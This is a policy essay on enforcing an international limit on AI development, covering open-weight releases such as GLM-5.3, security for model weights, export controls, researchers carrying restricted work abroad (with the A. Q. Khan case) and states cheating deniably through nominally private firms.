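Z.ai broke no known rule when it released GLM-5.3. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. It then published the weights on 25 August 2026, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

If an agreement banned such releases but a member state never made them illegal at home, a company that released weights would break no domestic law, but the state would be in breach of the agreement. Britain was in this position over the *Alabama*. If the state did pass a law and the company published anyway, that would usually be failed control. Discovering the release would not require an intelligence service, since the publisher normally announces it.

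Only the developer's home state is well placed to prevent publication. Other governments find out when the public does, and by then their citizens can already download the weights. One capable country outside the agreement could therefore supply weights to people in every member country.

### How close published models are to the best

The strongest open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are a few months behind the strongest closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the leaders in September. In October, the top eight models on one widely used ranking were all closed, according to a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

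AISI measured how many months open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result for general ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

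AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to doing so within weeks. One of those closed models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, while GLM-5.2, released ten weeks earlier, had scored zero.

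By August, however, Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of turning flaws into attacks, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. So GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the best closed model of the spring but was well behind the best of the summer. A government that wants to use this gap to repair vulnerable software has only months to do it.

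### What a government can require before a leak

#### Security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, sets out the standard scheme for protecting weights. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
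| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach level 5 without help from national security agencies. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted protections meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which is closest to level 3, but it did not claim it could stop the most capable states. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels as targets for models with particular dangerous abilities, but outsiders can't tell from these targets what the company has achieved. A government shouldn't rely on either company's word, and would do better to hire people to try to steal the weights.

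Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a 320-gigabyte file of weights would take 3.7 days to copy out, which gives guards time to notice. A thief can compress the file to shorten this time, or carry it out on a drive, so the company also needs physical checks and a rule that no employee can access the weights alone.

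Level 3 is probably too low for a model near the limit, because foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves and only the top two levels are designed to stop them. But strong security is expensive and slows research, so few companies will adopt it before they have to. The best time to require it is when the developer applies for its training licence, because a company that builds its defences after the run has already exposed the weights.

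#### Limits on who may hold copies

The risk of a leak grows with each organisation that holds a copy of the weights. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each holder has a 2% chance of leaking them in any year, independently of the others. With five holders, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. With 20 holders, it is about 33% in a year and about 70% over three years.

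Officials could require a licence for each transfer of the weights and a record of where each copy is and who can access it. Most customers don't need a copy, since they can use the model over a network while the developer keeps the weights. Researchers who do need the weights could work on the developer's premises or in a secure government facility. But a company with hundreds of millions of users has to run the model in many data centres, so limiting it to very few copies would also limit how many people it can serve.

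#### Review before release

Under a review rule, a developer would have to submit a model before publishing its weights, and officials could approve, delay or refuse the release. Z.ai's two weeks of testing with partners was a voluntary version of this, in which the company itself decided the outcome.

Reviewers should test the model with its refusals removed, because users will eventually have it in that form. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, so it described its findings on misuse as a lower bound. Reviewers also need to compare the model with what people can already download, because blocking its release achieves little if three published models can do the same thing.

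When the evidence is uncertain, officials have good reason to delay, because they can reverse a mistaken refusal the following month but can never reverse a mistaken approval. This doesn't justify indefinite delay, since refusals can also do harm and an agency that never has to defend them will refuse too much. A fixed deadline and a right of appeal would help. A delay is also more useful if defenders get the model in the meantime and can use it to find and fix flaws.

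### What American and Chinese law covers now

The United States briefly had a rule on exporting model weights, at least on paper. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, with exceptions for low-risk ones. For riskier countries, the Bureau planned to set security conditions on how companies stored the weights. It reasoned that weights were harder to control than chips because, once stolen, they "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

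The rule did not cover open-weight models, customers who used a closed model over a network, or closed models weaker than the best open one. A developer that published a strong model could therefore exempt other companies' weaker closed models from control.

The classification never had much effect. Exporters were due to begin complying on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule on rented chips formally removed 4E091, so American law no longer has a general export classification for model weights. The old one would not have stopped a company from publishing its weights.

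The government can still act against a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). It is debatable whether access to a model on someone else's servers is an "export", but sending the weights abroad looks much more like an ordinary export. Still, an order to one company is a poor substitute for a general rule, because officials have to know about the model and act before the weights leave.

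China may be moving the other way. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. According to AsiaOne, Beijing published draft controls on 23 AI technologies in October. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not restrict GLM-5.3, and it provides simplified licensing for open-source exports. If the final version treats publishing new weights as an export, Chinese developers would need permission for each release. That would give officials a basis for reviewing releases, though the licence would be a formality if they approved everything.

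Both countries would probably need new laws to comply with an agreed limit on weights. The American law would have to cover publication at home as well as exports, and it would face a free-speech challenge, since American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release point first to how people use the weights. AISI, which regards the release of dangerous models as a lasting risk, also lists the benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs direct access to the weights. Openness also helps defenders, who can study an attack with a model that won't refuse to discuss it.

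*Media Monitor* cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who thinks the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a massive concentration of power. Tech Policy Press adds that they promote competition by letting smaller businesses build specialised products. An AI limit strengthens this argument, because if nobody may train a better model or publish the best existing ones, the law protects the lead of the few companies that own them. A government that restricts publication should therefore make those companies offer access on fair terms.

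Outsiders can find faults in a published model that its developer missed, but releasing a repaired version does not stop people from misusing the original. Some defenders of open models compare them to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, honest users are safer once they install the new version. But someone who wants a model for its ability to attack computers has no reason to install a version without that ability.

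Opponents of open release argue mainly that it cannot be reversed. A developer that discovers a dangerous use of a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model, but once the weights are public it can only publish a warning. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that defenders benefit too. Their assessment deserves some caution because it comes from Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants America to develop more open models, also has a commercial interest, since his company sells the chips that run them.

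There was little evidence of actual harm in the autumn. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays a reply to Anthropic by Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*. Six weeks after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against the most alarming predictions, but six weeks is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

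Many people on both sides reject a total ban. Tech Policy Press calls one "a terrible idea" but argues that open models should face the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push users towards Chinese models and probably wouldn't slow China. This objection is strong if the United States acts alone and much weaker if China accepts the same rule, though a third country could still take over the market.

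An AI limit should probably prohibit the open release only of models that would be dangerous in anyone's hands and that no published model already matches. Most open releases would remain lawful. People would still disagree about which models are that dangerous, and reasonable reviewers might have reached different conclusions about GLM-5.3 from the 2026 evidence.

### What a limit can still achieve after a leak

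Someone who downloads a model can use it, but doesn't get the data, training code, chips or staff that produced it. 4o4-ai summarises an argument by Lambert that using a model well also takes computing power and software that don't come with the weights. Controls on chips therefore still matter after a leak. One copy of a model the size of GLM-5.3 runs on eight H100s, but a thousand copies need 8,000, and a chip register or a cloud provider's customer checks could reveal a cluster of that size.

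The limit also still restricts the training of a successor, although a leak makes it easier to break. Suppose a lawful model took 7 × 10^25 operations to train and its weights leak. Anyone who wants a model trained with 10^26 operations then has to supply only the remaining 3 × 10^25, which takes 8,700 H100s for 100 days instead of 29,000. If the leaked model took 9.9 × 10^25, the remainder takes only 290 H100s for the same period. Inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters. Whoever holds the weights could also use the model to help with their own research or to train other models by distillation.

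A compute cap should count all the operations that went into a model's ancestors, because otherwise companies could divide a large run into smaller ones. But under that rule, a student who makes even a tiny adjustment to a leaked model already above the cap has broken an international limit. The agreement could exempt additions below, say, 10^23 operations, which is about what 29 H100s can perform in 100 days. Officials would then be free to pursue organisations that are building something new.

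A successful limit would also make each leak matter for longer. Without a limit, developers quickly overtake a leaked model, and by AISI's figures open models would match its hacking skills within four to seven months. If an agreement stops developers from training anything better, the leaked model stays among the best until more efficient training lets others catch up. Countries that stop at a given level should therefore spend more on guarding their weights.

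A leak's effect on the balance between rivals depends on who gets the model. If a company publishes it, both governments can download it, so neither gains an exclusive advantage, though both face any dangers it brings. If one government secretly obtains a copy, it gains an advantage that the other may not know about. An agreement should therefore require a government to tell its partners as soon as it learns that weights have leaked, even before it knows who took them. The partners can then repair vulnerable software and watch for large deployments without waiting for a decision on who was responsible for the leak.

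## Researchers who carry forbidden work to another country

A leaked model is a finished product, but a researcher who moves abroad can take the knowledge needed to build the next one. If a state bans a line of AI research and a scientist continues it in another country, registering chips and guarding model weights does little to stop the work, because the scientist doesn't need to take either across the border.

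### What a researcher can carry

A researcher may carry code. The programs that train a model take up very little space, but copying them can leave a record on the company's computers. Methods are harder to trace, because an engineer who knows how to make training more efficient can write the method out from memory after moving.

Experienced researchers also know which ideas failed, which companies rarely publish. Suppose a team has ten plausible methods and must test each in a run of 10^24 operations to find the one that works. A new hire who already knows which one works saves the team nine runs, which is about as much computing as 2,600 H100s do in 100 days.

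Even someone who knows exactly how to train the 10^26 model in the invented case still needs about 29,000 H100s, but a better method lowers that number. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. An emigrant with an unpublished improvement of that size would need only about 4,000 chips. Countries that have some chips but not enough therefore have the most to gain.

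A ban on research is easier to evade than a cap on training because many experiments are small. One H100 could do the largest of Patel and Han's training runs in about seven hours. A small team working alone may miss methods whose benefits appear only in large training runs, so a recruit who has seen the results of such runs is more valuable.

### The A. Q. Khan case

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned to enrich uranium in the Netherlands and then helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. His case is probably the best-documented example of the problem, although parts of it are still disputed.

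#### What he took from the Netherlands

Khan joined the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO in May 1972. According to an extract from David Albright's book about Khan, FDO belonged to a contractor for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium. Urenco enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate out the form of uranium used in reactors and bombs. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. Late that year, he spent about 16 days at Urenco's plant in Almelo, helping to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge.

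Kernenergie in Nederland (2005) quotes a secret Dutch government report of 1979, which concluded that Khan had been in a position to gather all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge, probably including a newer design called the 4M. The version of the report published in 1980 did not mention the 4M, according to the same source.

In January 2006 the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, debated the case. The economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, said Khan had probably taken no blueprints, but had taken contacts with Urenco's suppliers and knowledge about them. A member of parliament objected that international inspectors had since found blueprints in Iran that were thought to match the Dutch ones.

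The suppliers were valuable either way. A researcher who knows whom to ask for each part can easily take that knowledge abroad, and it is hard to confiscate. By August 1975, while Khan was still at FDO, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium had contacted a Dutch company about equipment to control centrifuge motors, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

#### What the Dutch authorities knew

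According to a report in the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen, Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, said that Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman also said he was repeatedly offered a free ticket to Pakistan. He later lost his job. One member of parliament said in 2006 that Veerman had warned FDO's management many times and that nobody listened.

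In October 1975 FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work, at the urging of a security official from the economics ministry. A limited investigation found no reason to do more. Khan went to Pakistan that December and did not return to his job.

Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports that Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister at the time and later prime minister, claimed in 2005 that American intelligence had wanted the Dutch to leave Khan free so that it could follow him. The Carnegie Endowment also lists two occasions on which American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister in 2006, had told parliament he knew of no evidence for this. If Lubbers was right, the Netherlands tolerated the breach because an ally asked; otherwise, it was closer to a failure of control by officials who had suspicions but no proof.

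Donner said hard evidence emerged only around 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project became known. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court quashed the verdict because the summons had gone to the wrong address, and prosecutors gave up because Pakistan would not extradite him. The court file then disappeared. Donner thought archivists had probably destroyed it under the normal rules, but the judge who had sentenced Khan suspected somebody had lost it deliberately, Dawn reports.

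The Netherlands' partners learned of the breach late. According to Hansard (1980), a British member of parliament asked Margaret Thatcher in January 1980 why the Dutch had taken four years to inform Britain. She replied that she could not discuss the findings of the Dutch report, which Britain had received in confidence.

#### From buying to selling

In Pakistan, Khan ran the enrichment plant at Kahuta and bought equipment through a network of foreign companies and middlemen. From the late 1980s the network also sold centrifuge designs and parts, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. By the end, a businessman in Dubai arranged orders, a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and European engineers supplied machine tools and advice. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 advanced centrifuges based on a second-generation Urenco design, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The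 spread of nuclear know-how*.

In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying parts from the Malaysian factory to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

#### What Pakistan's leaders knew

Mark Fitzpatrick, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, describes a spectrum of state involvement in Khan's deals. Khan had the state's authority and money when he bought for Pakistan's own programme, while his sales to Libya were almost entirely private business. In the terms used for AI breaches, Khan took part in both state-directed and private breaches, using the same contacts.

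Most of the dispute is about the possibilities in between. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the IISS judged that Pakistan's government "should have known" what Khan was doing. The country's leaders may have chosen not to ask, which would be toleration. But Khan had great freedom to make his own deals, so officials could have known about the purchases and missed some of the sales. His own account settles little, because he later withdrew his confession and said the army had known of shipments to North Korea, which the government denied.

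Outsiders could not test either story because Pakistan let only its own military question Khan, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran* reports. Khan died in 2021. A government that blames a breach on one researcher will be more convincing if it lets foreign investigators interview that researcher.

### Criminal law that follows people abroad

The Dutch had no specific law against helping another country build a nuclear weapon. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and friend of Khan, said on television that he had supported Pakistan's bomb and helped with it on principle. In 2005 a court convicted him of an economic offence, sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, and fined him €100,000. Donner opposed a broader offence in the 2006 debate, arguing that scientists can't know how others will eventually use their knowledge.

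An AI agreement could require each state to make forbidden research a crime for its citizens anywhere, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons. Some American laws already apply to citizens abroad. Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency researcher, gave a talk in North Korea in 2019 after the State Department had refused him permission to go. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate sanctions and was sentenced to 63 months in prison. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have also needed a licence to support certain advanced chipmaking in China. The Dutch equipment maker ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers there.

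Such laws can be compatible with researchers' rights if they define the forbidden work narrowly and the accused get a fair trial. They are much less useful against someone who doesn't plan to come home. Extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and many states refuse to hand over their own citizens. The agreement should therefore oblige every member to extradite suspects or prosecute them itself, though this wouldn't bind countries outside the agreement.

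A law that covers only citizens is also too narrow. Khan was not a Dutch citizen, so a Dutch law of this kind would not have covered what he did in Pakistan. An AI law should also apply to anyone who learned restricted methods while working in the country, as long as they were told this when they started work.

### Sharing knowledge with foreigners

Under American "deemed export" rules, telling a foreigner something can count as exporting it, even if both people are in the same office in California. An employer needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee if it would need one to send the technology to that person's country. The rules exempt permanent residents, published information, and basic research meant for publication. The order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 used the same idea. An agreed research ban would probably require a new category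 for AI training methods.

Requiring licences for foreign staff burdens the laboratories that depend on them. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had come from China, slightly more than had come from the United States. If licences are slow, employers may stop hiring foreign researchers, who could then take their skills to a rival.

The Dutch parliament discussed a stricter version in 2006, when one member wanted to keep students from countries such as North Korea and Iran out of nuclear courses. Brinkhorst answered that the Netherlands screened individuals but did not exclude whole nationalities. He also warned that a general ban on sharing weapons knowledge would stop useful work on animal diseases, antidotes and protective clothing. The government still restricted Iranians' access to some nuclear studies in 2008, and the Dutch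 Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the restriction was unlawful discrimination. Britain requires many foreign students to get individual clearance for sensitive subjects, which is easier to defend than excluding them by nationality.

Secrecy duties can bind every employee, whatever their nationality. A company can forbid staff to reveal its methods, and a government can classify them. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private company discovered it. Nobody has settled whether that is constitutional. The US government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

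An employer can also use a non-compete clause to keep someone from joining a rival for a time. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, won't enforce these clauses against employees, while China allows them for up to two years. Secrecy can slow down safety research and hide violations of an AI limit from inspectors, so any secrecy duty should let employees report violations.

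### Travel limits in China

China restricts AI researchers' movements more than any other country. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and the news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes travel limits since the start of 2026 on leading staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September the spouses and children of some executives needed Beijing's permission even for short trips. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the government has not published a list of the people affected.

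Since 15 September 2026, China has also had a public rule that lets it bar citizens from leaving if they violate regulations on importing and exporting technology, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). People who break the law abroad may face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes the rule as covering people suspected of such violations, so officials may not need to prove one. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that the offences could be "vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

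An open society could hardly copy this. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, with exceptions for needs such as national security. The UN committee that interprets it said in 1999 that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. Democracies can restrict particular people on evidence of serious harm, which is different from restricting a whole profession. In 1981, for example, the US Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing CIA agents abroad.

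Exit controls can also backfire. Bloomberg suggested that China's controls may make ambitious researchers decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave, and those who leave before they are important enough to restrict may never return.

### Manus

Chinese officials' fear of losing talent grew after the sale of Manus, a company whose AI agent browses the web and writes reports. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In 2025 Butterfly Effect raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the move let it get around American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies.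 Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

China's planning commission then ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. By June 2026, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). By early September, Manus was operating independently again under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

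Manus broke no AI limit, but its case shows that a home government can keep considerable power over a company that has moved away. The buyer, Meta, was a large, visible company that could comply with Beijing's order. Beijing would find it much harder to act against a small group of researchers who emigrated and worked quietly. The order also came months after the purchase, and although Meta could return the company, its engineers would keep whatever they had learned from Manus.

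### Paying researchers to do something else

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists had little work and very low pay, and Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which opened in Moscow in 1994. It funded civilian research and paid the scientists' wages directly to them. Over about two decades it spent more than $800 million on some 2,700 projects involving over 70,000 scientists and engineers, or roughly $11,000 to $12,000 per person. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

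Evaluations were mixed. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2001 that the State Department did not know how many senior weapons scientists there were or where they all worked, and had no access to those at important institutes under Russia's defence ministry. Many participants also kept their old jobs and worked on the centre's projects only part-time.

Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber found more encouraging evidence in a survey of 602 Russian scientists, published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, but those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The grants may have made them less willing to go, or the scientists who won them may have had better prospects anyway.

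Paying researchers raises few objections about rights, but AI researchers would cost far more. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each $1 million would cost $5 billion a year and still not match the best private offers. In 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A research ban would reduce those offers wherever governments enforced it, so the payments might need to compete only with employers outside the agreement. Payments would still not keep someone like Khan from leaving, since he offered to help Pakistan out of patriotism.

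### Verifying a ban on research

The MIRI draft covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as training spread over unmonitored sites and better AI chips. An international office would classify each activity as either prohibited or controlled, and states could allow controlled activities under monitoring. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Each state's own agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and give them a secure way to report any forbidden discovery they made by accident.

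American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research and track where they work. They could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations. An official from the researcher's home state may observe the interviews to prevent misconduct, though few people will accuse their employer in front of their own government.

Tracking where researchers work may reveal more than tracking what they publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were building a bomb. Under a research ban, everyone would stop publishing, so a lack of papers would reveal little. But inspectors would have a lead if several experts left their jobs and nobody could say where they had gone.

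Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research, wherever it took place.

Scher and colleagues think only hundreds of people are critical to building the best models, which would make such tracking feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. As training becomes more efficient, more of them could do dangerous work. A few researchers with ordinary hardware could also pursue a different approach to AI, according to the draft's notes, and interviews would probably miss them unless a colleague reported them.

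The draft therefore relies heavily on whistleblowers. It would forbid firing them for their warnings, which Veerman said happened to him, and would require states to offer them asylum and safe passage. It also lists "restriction of movement" among the forbidden forms of retaliation. China's exit controls may keep researchers from carrying forbidden work abroad, but they would be hard to reconcile with this rule because they also let the government decide which witnesses can leave.

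## Firms with ties to the state and deniable cheating

A government that decides which engineers may leave the country probably has some influence over the companies that employ them. It could use that influence to break an AI limit while appearing to keep it. A nominally private developer would suit this purpose better than an army laboratory, because its acts, unlike the army's, usually don't count as the state's own. The developer also already has the chips and engineers, and its computing bills would not look unusual.

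In the hypothetical case, a rival would therefore look for ties between the company and its government. It would almost certainly find some, because most large AI companies in the United States and China have them.

### How a state could cheat through a company

The simplest way to pay for a forbidden run is to hide the money in an ordinary procurement contract. A defence ministry could order a translation system worth $20 million and pay $160 million for it. The extra $140 million would rent enough computing for a run of 10^26 operations. The only trace might be the high price, but armies often overpay for software, and outsiders seldom know what a custom system should cost.

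A state fund can buy **shares** instead and use its seat on the board to ask for the run. The share register would show the investment and its date, but it would not prove that the fund asked for the run, because governments also buy shares to create jobs or make a profit. In March 2025 Z.ai, then called Zhipu, raised about $137 million from investors that included funds backed by the city of Hangzhou. That is almost exactly the rental cost of the invented run, but Hangzhou had an obvious innocent reason to invest, since it wants to be a centre of the AI industry.

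Influence through a ruling party or a security service may require no money. An official inside the company, or an intelligence officer who visits it, can make the request in conversation. An investigator might find only evidence of access, such as appointments, visits and former officials on the payroll. Yet a careful rival should hope to see regular meetings between a company and its own country's intelligence services, because the company needs their help to guard valuable model weights against foreign spies.

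In a **shared laboratory**, company engineers could do the run on a university's or the army's chips and keep it out of the company's logs. Joint papers, staff with two employers and shared accounts on the machines would reveal the company's connection to the laboratory. Universities everywhere share laboratories with companies, partly because chips are expensive.

A government can also **signal informally that it will not enforce the rule**. A minister may say so over dinner, or inspectors may drop a case against one company, leading others to infer that they won't be punished either. The state then tolerates a breach but does not direct it. The evidence is a pattern of weak enforcement, such as years without an inspection at one company, but an honest inspectorate with too few staff or weak evidence could leave the same pattern.

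### China's civil-military fusion policy

China openly encourages several of these ties. After 1978 Deng Xiaoping urged state arms companies to make civilian goods as well, to help the civilian economy. Hu Jintao introduced civil-military fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence policy (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*). Xi also wants the armed forces to draw on civilian technology and wants more companies to compete for military contracts.

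The passage on military-civil fusion in the Chinese cabinet's AI development plan of July 2017 tells research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry to set up regular channels of communication, share research facilities and transfer AI technology in both directions. The National Intelligence Law of the same year obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law". The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation wherever at least three members work, which covers almost any sizeable company. These texts establish what officials can ask for, but not how often they ask or how readily companies agree.

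Experts disagree about how much the policy has achieved. In 2019 Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, argued that any technology a Chinese company had would reach the army if the army wanted it. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai replied in a 2021 report, *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, that American officials were overstating a policy that was still largely an aspiration and faced serious bureaucratic obstacles. Tai Ming Cheung's 2022 book *Innovate to Dominate* took the policy more seriously, treating it as part of Xi's wider effort to tie the economy to national security.

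McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), have some of the best data. They collected 2,857 public notices in which the Chinese military announced AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, and studied the 338 organisations that won at least two. The 243 companies among them that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts in total, more than state-owned companies or research institutions, but state-owned companies won the most valuable ones. This suggests that the military has opened up to private suppliers, but McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fusion policy is the reason.

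The published contracts are too small to suggest that the military is secretly paying for frontier models. The 2,090 notices that gave a value added up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. That total would rent enough computing for fewer than four runs of 10^26 operations. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds the military's published requests "strikingly explicit" and suggests that the military is trying to attract commercial suppliers. But these data exclude secret contracts, and a state would be unlikely to announce an order for a forbidden model.

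It is also hard to tell whether a company is private. The top supplier in the data without declared state ownership was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts. Its parent, iFlytek, reportedly sold its stake in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives. Another supplier, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, also reports no state ownership, but its founder came from a state aircraft design institute and two regional governments invested in it. McFaul and colleagues classified companies by how the companies described themselves, and acknowledge that many almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

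### What Washington says about Chinese AI companies

The Pentagon publishes a list of "Chinese military companies", often called the 1260H list after the section of the law that requires it. It added Tencent in 2025 and Alibaba and Baidu on 8 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military*, 2026). The list now has 188 entries (Tang, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026). It covers companies that the Chinese military controls or that contribute to China's defence industry, so a listing does not necessarily mean that the state runs the company.

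All three companies deny the charge. Tencent called its listing a mistake. Alibaba said it was not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu saw "no credible justification" for its own listing, according to Global Times' *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026). Alibaba sued in June. *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026) reports that a federal judge sided with Alibaba in October, ruling that the government may not deny contracts to companies merely because they use lobbyists who also work for Alibaba. The ruling did not settle whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

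The Pentagon's published reasons for listing a company can be very thin. Tang reports that it listed WuXi AppTec, a pharmaceutical services company, because a state agency "indirectly owned" it and because it was "indirectly affiliated" with the army and the defence industry regulator. Many large Chinese companies could have similar links. Politics may also affect which companies are listed. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a version of the list that included Alibaba and Baidu and dropped two memory chip makers, then withdrew it within minutes. The June version restored the two chip makers.

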